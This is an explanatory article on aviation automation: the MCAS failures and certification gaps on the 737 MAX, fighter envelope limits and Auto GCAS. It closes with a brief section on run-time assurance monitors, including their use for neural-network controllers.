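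Turning it on restored the crew's only effective means of correcting the stabilizer, but it also let MCAS move the stabilizer again. The two short inputs did not noticeably move the stabilizer. About five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down from 2.3 units to 1.0. As that command was ending, the crew's pull weakened from 100 to 78 pounds, and within 3.5 seconds the nose went from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it. They pulled again, with a calculated force of up to 110 pounds according to EAIB's summary, or up to 180 according to its history of the flight, but the nose kept dropping. The aircraft was at about 500 knots and more than 40 degrees nose-down when the recordings ended, 23 seconds after the last MCAS command began, and everyone on board died in the crash.

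### Where the US and French investigators disagreed with Ethiopia's

EAIB published its report in December 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report's probable cause, which begins "Repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS". The US and French investigators, who had taken part in the investigation, accepted that MCAS had made these inputs, but objected to what EAIB wrote about the sensor and what it left out about the crew.

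EAIB blamed the sensor failure on production defects. It pointed to faults on the aircraft in the months before the crash, including erratic altitude readings and a failed auxiliary power unit, and argued that a bird strike could explain none of them. The NTSB (2023) concluded that the vane had broken off, most likely because a bird hit it. The flight data fit the NTSB's explanation better, because the two vanes' readings agreed until the aircraft left the ground, and then one changed by about 60 degrees in under a second. The earlier faults may have been real but unrelated to the vane. The cause of the failure made little difference to how MCAS behaved, because its logic did not distinguish between a broken vane, a miscalibrated one and a real stall.

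The argument about the crew was more heated. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself after EAIB left them out of the final report. The NTSB said the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that both foreign agencies accused EAIB of ignoring or suppressing information from the flight recorders.

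According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the two agencies considered pilot error a critical contributing factor. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, accepted Boeing's responsibility for the accidents but called the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed". Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died on the flight, was distressed by the accounts disputing the report.

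EAIB's own timeline gives the critics some support. The crew left the engines near take-off power, did not fully correct the trim before switching off the electric trim, and later switched it back on. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered a revised runaway stabilizer procedure, and Ethiopian Airlines' records show that the airline had added it to the flight manual. A note in the procedure said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column forces before switching it off. The procedure also required them to leave the switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

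The crew had reasons for some of this. The captain's display showed a speed below the false stall-warning speed, and his stick shaker never stopped, so reducing power would have looked dangerous to him. By the time he turned the trim back on, the hand wheel had failed and both pilots were tiring. The critics are right that an accident report should examine these decisions, and EAIB's probable cause does not explain why the cutout switches failed to save the aircraft. But the crew had also identified the right switches in 35 seconds, despite a stick shaker and several false warnings, and the design relied on them to do even better, which was a lot to expect.

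### Neither a hard limit nor a soft one

A hard limit holds the aircraft at a set boundary, and a soft limit makes the controls heavier there. MCAS had a threshold for starting but did not hold the aircraft to any boundary. Once triggered, it moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whether the stabilizer was at 5 units or 2.

A pilot could easily reverse a single MCAS command with a thumb, using far less force than it takes to stall a 777. But MCAS could issue another command five seconds after the pilot let go, and the software did not track how far the stabilizer had already moved. Only the mechanical stop limited the total movement, and the FAA concluded that repeated commands could move the stabilizer too far for the crew to counter with the elevator alone.

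Overriding MCAS therefore required attention more than strength. The Lion Air captain had to notice and fully correct a new command about every 15 seconds, indefinitely, and the aircraft crashed about a minute after he handed the task to someone who did not know what it involved. Using the cutout switches ended that task, but it also disabled the electric trim that the Ethiopian crew still needed to undo what MCAS had already done.

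## How MCAS passed its safety assessment and how it was corrected

Boeing first designed the 737 MAX's MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It later extended the function to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further, without updating the safety analysis. That analysis assumed pilots would notice a fault and correct it within seconds. After the two crashes, Boeing rewrote the software so that the crew could still control the aircraft after a fault, even if they reacted slowly. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

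### From high-speed turns to low-speed stalls

An earlier version of MCAS flew on a military tanker based on Boeing's 767. On the MAX, Boeing first intended it for manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn, which airline pilots have almost no reason to fly. In a wind-up turn, the pilot keeps tightening the turn at high speed, so that the load factor and angle of attack rise together.

During flight tests, Boeing found a second problem, which was that the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed with the flaps up. Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). At half the speed, the stabilizer has to move about four times as far for the same effect. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing increased the maximum command to 2.5 degrees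 as it expanded MCAS.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had analysed failures of Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers, whom the FAA had brought together from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators, saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of anything after Revision C. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the low-speed extension either.

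Boeing had decided that no update was necessary because it considered high speed the critical case. A given stabilizer movement does have more effect at high speed, but the low-speed values allowed larger movements, which made MCAS powerful in the minutes after take-off, when an aircraft has little height to lose.

A separate Boeing analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack vanes, it considered only the worst case, in which one vane fails completely and the other gives false readings. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis supposedly also covered false readings from a single vane, because they seemed less severe. But a single failure is far more likely than a double one, and MCAS had made false readings from one vane much more dangerous.

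### What the rating "Major" avoided

Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. By convention, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one up to once in ten million. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in the normal flight envelope as major, which means it might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload.

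The Indonesian investigators found that this rating also did not require Boeing to perform the more rigorous analyses used for hazardous and catastrophic failures. These include failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each component's failure, and fault tree analysis, which works back from a dangerous outcome to its possible causes. A fault tree for MCAS moving the stabilizer when it should not would have shown that a false reading from a single vane was enough to cause it.

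The rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made these assumptions, among others, for MCAS as it did for all its models:

1. Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots immediately relieve a heavy control force by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
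4. Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

Under these assumptions, Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. The reasoning was circular because the assumption about pilots led to a mild rating, which meant Boeing did not have to do analyses that might have shown that the assumption was wrong.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator and repeated the tests after extending MCAS to low speeds. Accounts of these tests conflict. Boeing told the NTSB that they included an unwanted activation to MCAS's maximum authority, but Creedy reports that the Indonesian investigators found Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations.

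Boeing also rated one MCAS failure as hazardous, in a part of the envelope where it assumed the aircraft would spend a thousandth of its time. It multiplied the two probabilities:

$$\underbrace{10^{-4}}_{\text{system fails}} \times \underbrace{10^{-3}}_{\text{aircraft is there}} = 10^{-7}$$

The system could then fail once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the target of once in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the factor of a thousand came from guidance on choosing flight-test cases and was not a standard way to show that a system is safe. Multiplying the two probabilities is also valid only if the failure does not itself take the aircraft out of its normal envelope, and a stabilizer running nose-down can do that.

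### The four-second pilot

The guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. The reviewers found that manufacturers had turned this into a design assumption. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer moves

$$0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees}$$

in four seconds, which a pilot could easily correct. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain was already pulling on the column, but he did not begin to trim until about 12 seconds after the first activation started. By then MCAS had moved the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees.

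Boeing used an even smaller error in another certification test, which was meant to show that the aircraft was controllable when out of trim. The error was 0.6 degrees, the distance the stabilizer moves in three seconds at the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. Three seconds at MCAS's rate would have given 0.8 degrees, and a full MCAS command was about four times the tested error.

The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA's reaction times. The three-second figure goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It also came from test flying, where the pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Yet manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

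Another problem the NTSB identified was that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer without simulating the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop, but they did not have to deal with the stick shaker and other warnings that a false vane reading set off on the real flights.

In a test with only one symptom, the pilot knows what to fix, but a crew facing several at once must first work out which one matters most. The NTSB compared the MAX accidents with Air France 447 in this respect and made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to have manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. Another was to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and a third was to set standards for cockpit systems that show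 crews the most urgent action.

### Why the FAA did not catch it

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Boeing had spread the system's description and safety analysis across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA's technical staff could not easily have learned from these documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

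According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), a government report found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes to MCAS, but the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. The agency's engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. The reviewers reported signs of undue pressure on the unit's employees.

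Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had it. The reviewers disagreed, because the MAX used its stabilizer to change how the control column felt, and the regulations had not been written with that use in mind. They thought that if the FAA had understood this, it would probably have required a formal paper on the issue, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

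They could not rule out that MCAS and related functions served as a stall protection system, a description Boeing rejected. The classification mattered because FAA guidance does not accept a stall identification system that a single failure can set off, and a false reading from one vane could set off MCAS.

The rules for updated aircraft also contributed. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an existing design must show that the changed parts, and any parts affected by the change, meet the applicable standards. Boeing had not changed the vanes and MCAS did not affect them, so the process did not cover how the vanes affected MCAS.

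The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. The two findings are compatible, but the second is more worrying for anyone who relies on that process for other aircraft.

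### The four main corrections

The FAA let Boeing keep MCAS, because the MAX would not meet the rules on column force without it or something comparable. Boeing changed the software in four main ways:

| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| One false vane could trigger MCAS | The software compares both vanes and turns MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS started afresh after the pilot trimmed | It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
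| Repeated commands could outweigh the elevator | A cap on total movement leaves the pilot enough elevator to control the aircraft |
| A faulty flight computer could run the trim | Each of the two computers checks the other's trim commands |

The revised software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns off both MCAS and the speed trim function for the rest of the flight. A caution light comes on, but it requires no action from the crew. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because two accurate vanes can differ slightly, due to manufacturing tolerances and differences in airflow on each side of the fuselage. The false readings on the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights were off by far more.

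With only two vanes, the computers cannot tell which one is wrong, but they do not need to, because the aircraft can continue safely without MCAS. The FAA checked this by testing the MAX's stall behaviour with the function on and off. Turning MCAS off when the vanes disagree avoids the problem on the Lufthansa A321, where the protection kept acting on false data.

If the vanes agree within 5.5 degrees, the software uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the right vane correctly reads 4 degrees and a faulty left vane swings between 0 and 8. The readings never differ by more than 4 degrees, so the comparison does not detect the fault. An average of the two readings would swing between 2 and 6 degrees, but once the middle value reaches 4, it stays there.

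MCAS can still run on one vane, because the computers ignore a vane when the aircraft detects a failure in its electrical circuit. An undetected failure of the remaining vane on the same flight could then trigger MCAS. The FAA considers two independent failures extremely improbable, but a shared cause such as ice could affect both vanes at once. In either case, the next two corrections limit the effect.

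The new MCAS can start only if the angle of attack goes from low to high after the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand, and it activates only once each time this happens. On both accident flights, the false reading was already high when the flaps came up, so the low-to-high requirement alone should have kept the new MCAS from starting, even if it had not compared the two vanes.

The pilot's trim switches now pause MCAS without resetting it. Suppose MCAS is allowed to move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and has moved it 1.5 degrees when the pilot trims back. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS can add at most one more degree, and only if the angle of attack is still rising. After that, it cannot act again until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold.

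**The cap.** The computers record the stabilizer's position when MCAS first acts. If the stabilizer later gets too far from that position, they turn MCAS and speed trim off. In symbols, MCAS may continue only while

$$s_{\text{ref}} - s < L$$

where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the recorded position, $s$ the current one and $L$ the limit. Boeing set $L$ so that the pilot can always hold level flight and manoeuvre with the column alone, without touching the trim or cutout switches. On the hypothetical aircraft described earlier, where full elevator offsets ten degrees of stabilizer, $L$ would have to be well under ten. The FAA does not expect the cap ever to come into use, since the single activation should already keep the movement small.

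While testing the new software in a simulator, the FAA and Boeing found that a very rare fault inside a flight computer could also move the stabilizer, and that the pilots would have to respond quickly. The two computers now calculate the trim command from the same data. If their results differ for a total of one second, the healthy computer blocks the other's commands. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer would move only about a quarter of a degree in that time. This check would not catch a false reading from a vane, because both computers would use it. Airlines also may no longer carry passengers on a MAX with only one working flight computer.

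The FAA found that some of the wires controlling the stabilizer motor were too close together to meet a 2007 rule, so a short circuit might also have made the trim run by itself. Boeing rerouted the wires.

### Safety must not depend on a fast crew

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA looked at the same aircraft's flight the night before, which had landed safely. It concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work out what was wrong and fix it with existing procedures. It therefore issued a revised procedure as an interim measure and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash followed four months later.

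By 2020 the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew performing a non-normal procedure". Pilots still have procedures and can stop MCAS with the trim or cutout switches, but the aircraft has to remain controllable with the column while they work out what is happening, however long that takes.

With MCAS, Boeing relied on the pilot first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's own instructions for safe design already called for removing a hazard, or limiting it through design features and warnings, before relying on the pilot.

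The FAA checked the new design with simulated failures and with four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad. Boeing prepared seven scenarios, including a vane that breaks off during take-off and a vane that reads 40 degrees wrong, and each crew flew at least four of them. These tests included the alerts that the original tests had left out. Four crews are too few to show how the slowest or most confused airline crews would behave. But the new design does not need a fast response, so the tests are better evidence for it than they would have been for the old one.

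### EASA's conditions and the critics

EASA let the MAX return in January 2021 with its own conditions. It allowed crews to pull a circuit breaker to silence a stick shaker set off by a false reading, so that it would not distract them for the rest of the flight. It also temporarily banned the use of the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. Boeing agreed to work on making the aircraft more resistant to vane failures. A third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other sensors, would let the computers identify which vane is wrong when the two disagree.

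Staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during recertification. If so, those tests are weak evidence of how fast ordinary pilots respond. This matters less for the new design than for the original, because comparing the vanes, limiting MCAS to one activation and capping its movement all work without any action by the crew. The allegation does more damage to trust in the FAA's independence, which investigators had already found lacking in the original certification.

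Other critics worried about the hand wheel, which the Ethiopian crew had been unable to turn. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on the wheel. The FAA then required Boeing to calculate those forces, check them in flight and measure how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up. The FAA also flew its own tests and concluded that pilots could trim by hand well enough even after the most critical failures. Under the revised procedure, pilots slow the aircraft before trimming by hand.

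### The rules that followed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. It also required a more modern crew-alerting system on new designs that weren't certified within two years. Boeing was going to miss that deadline with the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Congress exempted them in 2022, but in return required improved angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. It also required Boeing's customers to add both to MAX aircraft already in service. EASA had wanted much the same improvements.

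In August 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on system safety assessments. An advisory group had recommended changes more than 20 years earlier, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The new rule makes the criteria more consistent across an aircraft's systems, including flight controls. It also deals with hidden faults that become dangerous only when something else fails, but it does not replace the four-second assumption with a better number.

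The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA agreed to all of them. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed two as open. The first is to improve the procedures and records of the FAA group that evaluates what pilots need to know about a new aircraft. The second is to update the Changed Product Rule, under which the MAX's unchanged vanes were not reviewed.

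## Fighter systems that already act against or without the pilot

The F-16's flight computers prevent the pilot from exceeding a set combination of angle of attack and load factor. The Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 have limits that the pilot can override. Since 2014, many F-16s have also carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The US Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots.

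### The F-16's limits and its deep stall

The F-16 was the first fighter with fully fly-by-wire controls. Terry Lutz, who was a manager on the F-16 programme before he flew the A330 and 777 in the 1999 comparison, explained the aircraft's limits at a Flight Test Safety Committee workshop. Flight tests showed that at an angle of attack of about 29 degrees, the F-16 no longer tended to keep its nose pointed into the airflow. Beyond that it could swing sideways out of control, so engineers limited the angle of attack to about 25 degrees in 1 g flight.

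The angle-of-attack limit is lower at high g. Up to 15 degrees, the pilot can demand as much as 9 g. Between 15 and 25.5 degrees, the computers allow progressively less g. If the permitted load fell linearly from 9 g to 1 g over that range, a pilot at 20 degrees could pull a little over 5 g.

At an angle of attack of 26 degrees, the F-16's rudder stops responding to the pedals altogether. The flight computers also limit the roll rate, which can normally reach 300 degrees per second, when the aircraft is slow, when its angle of attack is high, or when the tail surfaces are already deflected to hold the nose down. The same tail surfaces control both pitch and roll, so a pilot who used their full movement to roll would have none left to control pitch.

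The first prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed on its sixth flight after its control surfaces reached their limits. It was landing in gusty wind when the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response began to amplify each other. The pilot escaped with a broken arm. The Eurofighter Typhoon, like the F-16, limits angle of attack and load factor automatically, so its pilot can pull hard without watching either.

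General Dynamics took its F-16 design to the wind tunnel more than 200 times, but its engineers discovered the deep stall only in flight tests beyond the aircraft's limits. Test pilots climbed at 80 degrees nose-up and rolled with full stick at 180 knots, so that the aircraft ran out of speed and fell at a very high angle of attack. It normally recovered, but on one flight it stayed balanced at that angle and no stick movement brought the nose down. The pilot had to use a parachute fitted to the aircraft for the tests.

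The computers were already moving the tail to push the nose down, but this was not enough. Engineers saw in the recordings that the pilot's repeated stick movements had rocked the nose slightly, so they added the manual pitch override, a switch that gives the pilot direct control of the tail and lets it move further. Code One (1986), a magazine about the F-16, explains how to use it in an inverted deep stall. The pilot holds the switch, pushes the stick fully forward, waits for the nose to move or counts to about three, and then pulls. In an upright deep stall, the pilot pulls first and then pushes. The first movement starts the nose swinging, and the second uses that swing to bring the aircraft out of the stall.

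F-16 pilots also began moving about 1,200 pounds of fuel forward after take-off. This improved the aircraft's balance but made it slower to pitch.

Another gap appeared in service when an F-16 carrying heavy loads under its wings pitched up and rolled towards defending fighters. The aircraft went out of control and the pilot ejected. Engineers added a switch that the pilot uses to lower the angle-of-attack and g limits when the aircraft carries such loads, so the limits are right only if the pilot has set the switch correctly.

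Pilots can practice using the F-16's manual pitch override, which partly resolves John Lauber's objection that pilots could not train to use an override button. An instructor can put the aircraft into a deep stall and let an ordinary squadron pilot recover with the switch, because the stall behaves the same way every time. The F-16's limits have also worked well. Lutz recalled that the older F-4, which had no such protection, had a loss-of-control accident about every two months when he flew it, while the F-16 still had an excellent record after 40 years.

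### Softer limits on the MiG-29 and Su-27

The MiG-29's designers also had to deal with loss of control, which had destroyed several prototypes. Above an angle of attack of about 25 degrees, the ailerons could roll the aircraft the wrong way. The designers improved the airflow over the nose, linked the rudders to the ailerons and fitted a "stick kicker", which resists when the pilot pulls towards an excessive angle of attack. Valery Menitskii, Mikoyan's chief test pilot, said that a pilot who overrode it could reach large angles. The aircraft had no g limiter, so the pilot could exceed its 9.5 g load limit by pulling too hard at high speed.

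The main reason for allowing this was the advantage it gave in combat. John Farley, a British test pilot who flew the MiG-29 in 1990, argued that its pilots could rely on five degrees more angle of attack than an opponent whose computers enforced a limit. In a slow turning fight, that could be enough for a pilot to point the nose at the other aircraft first.

The advantage is limited because an aircraft at a very high angle of attack slows down quickly and becomes an easy target. The "cobra", an air-show manoeuvre in which the nose rises past the vertical and drops back, requires the pilot to override the limiter. Menitskii called it a "circus event", and Soviet squadrons did not allow it in routine training.

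The Su-27 has fly-by-wire controls. According to Pogossyan, Simonov and colleagues in *Generation of Su-27 Fighter*, it came out of a Soviet order for fighters that would outdo new American designs, which were meant to manoeuvre at angles of attack of 25 degrees or more. Earlier fighters had stayed below 20. A gaming forum thread, *Sukhoi Su-27/30/33/35/37 Flanker series & Su-34 Fullback*, includes what appears to be an extract from the manual for an export version, though the source means the numbers need some caution. The extract puts the aircraft's limit at 24 degrees. If the pilot overpowers the limiter by three degrees, the aircraft starts to rock slightly, and it stalls at 8 to 14 degrees past the limit.

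The Su-27 also has a direct-control mode for when the fly-by-wire system fails. DCS World's *Su-27*, a description from a flight-simulator company, warns that the limiter does not work in this mode and that pilots should stay below 10 degrees.

How firm a limit needs to be therefore depends partly on what happens when the aircraft exceeds it. An F-16 that exceeded its limit could enter a deep stall, which the pilot could escape only by using a special switch. The MiG-29 was much more forgiving, and Menitskii said in 1990 that none had been lost to an unrecoverable loss of control since the changes to the prototypes. Menitskii worked for the manufacturer, but Farley also found that flying the MiG-29 at its limits took no special skill.

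The MiG-29's stick also had a button that a disoriented pilot could press to return the aircraft to level flight. It could help only if the pilot was conscious and had noticed the problem.

### How Auto GCAS works

Flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, according to US Air Force estimates in Air & Space Forces Magazine. This is probably because a pilot whose engine fails usually has time to eject, whereas one who is unconscious or looking elsewhere does not know to eject.

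Auto GCAS is meant for that pilot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, give its main requirements. The system works like this:

1. The computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights, plus a safety buffer.
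3. While the path clears the terrain, it leaves the controls to the pilot, however steep the dive.
4. When the path no longer clears the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. As soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, it ends the manoeuvre and returns control. It notifies the pilot at the start and the end.

The hard part is deciding when to act. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and a recovery that starts too early could spoil an attack. Engineers therefore measure the "time available", which is how long the recovery could still wait before the aircraft would scrape the ground. Using the pull-up formula from earlier, it is roughly

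$$T = \frac{h - h_{\text{roll}} - R\,(1-\cos\gamma)}{V\sin\gamma}$$

where $h$ is the height above the ground, $h_{\text{roll}}$ the height lost while rolling level, $\gamma$ the dive angle, $V$ the speed and $R$ the pull-up radius.

An F-16 in a 45-degree dive at 800 feet per second (about 475 knots) loses 566 feet of height every second. If it needs one second to roll level and the 5 g pull-up then takes another 1,455 feet, the whole recovery needs about 2,020 feet. The time available before the recovery must start is 1.7 seconds at 3,000 feet and 1.4 seconds at 2,800 feet.

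In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. Engineers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds of time available. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation does not count as a nuisance. In the example, it should stay inactive at 3,000 feet but may act at 2,800, about a third of a second later.

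Auto GCAS always uses the same manoeuvre, even when a climbing turn might clear a hill by a wider margin. Engineers could check a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots already knew it from training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots more positive about the system.

### Why preventing a collision comes last

Auto GCAS has three priorities, in this order:

1. Do no harm. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it out of control. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. The system stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high.
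2. Do not interfere. The system must not act during landings. The pilot can turn it off or choose between two levels of protection, one of which has smaller buffers for low flying. The terrain map has to be accurate enough to avoid needless recoveries.
3. Prevent collisions. The system must act when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain and its buffer, and stop when the aircraft is clear.

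Auto GCAS puts avoiding collisions last among its priorities, and Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. If the navigation unit fails while the aircraft is heading for a hill, the first priority requires Auto GCAS to do nothing, and the aircraft may crash. Acting would be worse, because with wrong data about which way is up, the computer might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

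The order also reflects what pilots would do after a false alarm. During development, one pilot said that a single automatic pull-up with no ground nearby would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving it unable to save anyone. Lift doors have the opposite priority and should reopen whenever someone might be in the way, because an unnecessary reopening delays the lift by only a few seconds.

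The Air Line Pilots Association said Airbus's idea of an automatic pull-up would be "unconscionable" unless pilots could override it. Auto GCAS performs this kind of pull-up, but the pilot can interrupt it, so it meets the association's condition.

### The F-16 over Arizona, May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student pilot was training in an F-16 over Arizona. While turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots, the student passed out, because high g drains blood from the brain. The turn became a dive. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, an average of

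$$\frac{9{,}000 \text{ feet}}{10 \text{ seconds}} = 900 \text{ feet per second}$$

or more. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" at 12,500 feet and again at 11,000. A cockpit voice called out the altitude just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet. At 9,000 feet the instructor shouted the order a third time, and at that moment Auto GCAS took over. It rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

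A two-second delay would have used up about 1,800 feet, leaving less than 1,200. A system that waited for the pilot's permission could easily have taken that long. Even a conscious pilot might have been too late. With the four-second reaction time that Boeing assumed for MCAS, a pilot responding to the altitude warning would have started to recover at about 7,400 feet, some 1,600 feet lower than Auto GCAS did.

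The student later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system, in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George. George, a pilot from the same test squadron, died in 2001 with a photographer when their jet hit the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the squadron's commander said that Auto GCAS, which their jet did not have, could have saved them.

### Saves, tests and missing figures

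The student's case was the fourth confirmed save. The highest official count, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The system was added to the F-35 in 2019, and Air Force technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026, as Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows.

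These counts are stronger evidence than most accident statistics because each save is a specific event, and investigators can use the flight recording to see where the aircraft was heading. But they cover only successes, so a full assessment would also need to include how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway and how often Auto GCAS acted when it should not have.

The tests before it entered service partly fill the gap. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. With no failures in $N$ independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about $3/N$, here one in 560. Repeated recoveries in similar conditions are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The tests also concern recoveries that the testers wanted, so they provide little evidence about false ones.

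AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 collisions with the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give the same percentage as the system's reliability, which is a different claim, because a perfectly reliable system could still fail to prevent some collisions, for example if the pilot had turned it off.

None of these accounts gives a rate of nuisance activations in service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems from the field. Pilots have kept the system on often enough for it to save a dozen of them, which is the best sign that false recoveries are rare.

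### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a controller's commands while the aircraft is flying and changes them only if they would break a safety limit. The controller sends a desired command, $u_{\text{des}}$. The monitor looks at this command and at the state of the aircraft, then sends the actual command, $u_{\text{act}}$, to the controls. In one common design it solves

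$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\,\lVert u - u_{\text{des}}\rVert \quad \text{so that } u \text{ keeps the aircraft safe}$$

The monitor chooses the safe command closest to the controller's command. If the controller commands 8 g and the safe maximum is 7 g, the aircraft gets 7 g. If the controller commands 5 g, the monitor changes nothing.

Auto GCAS has a simpler design than a filter that adjusts each command. It passes the pilot's commands through unchanged until the last moment, then replaces them entirely with a recovery manoeuvre. This switch is more abrupt, but it needs less computing power and engineers can test the manoeuvre in advance.

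Either kind of monitor needs a careful definition of "safe". It is not enough for the aircraft to be within its limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the wall can be saved only if

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

where $a$ is its strongest braking. For this car, $a$ would have to be about 167 times the acceleration due to gravity.

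The diving F-16 in the earlier example is in the same situation at 2,000 feet. Its speed, load factor and angle of attack may all be within limits, but a recovery needs 2,020 feet, so the aircraft can no longer avoid hitting the ground. A monitor has to predict the recovery and act while one is still possible, because checking only whether the aircraft is above the ground would make it act too late.

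The monitor applies the same limits on load, altitude or position whether the command comes from a human pilot, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network, and it needs no information about how the command was chosen. This makes run-time assurance attractive for AI, because engineers cannot yet check every decision a large neural network might make but may be able to check a much simpler monitor. They also do not have to repeat that work each time someone retrains the network.

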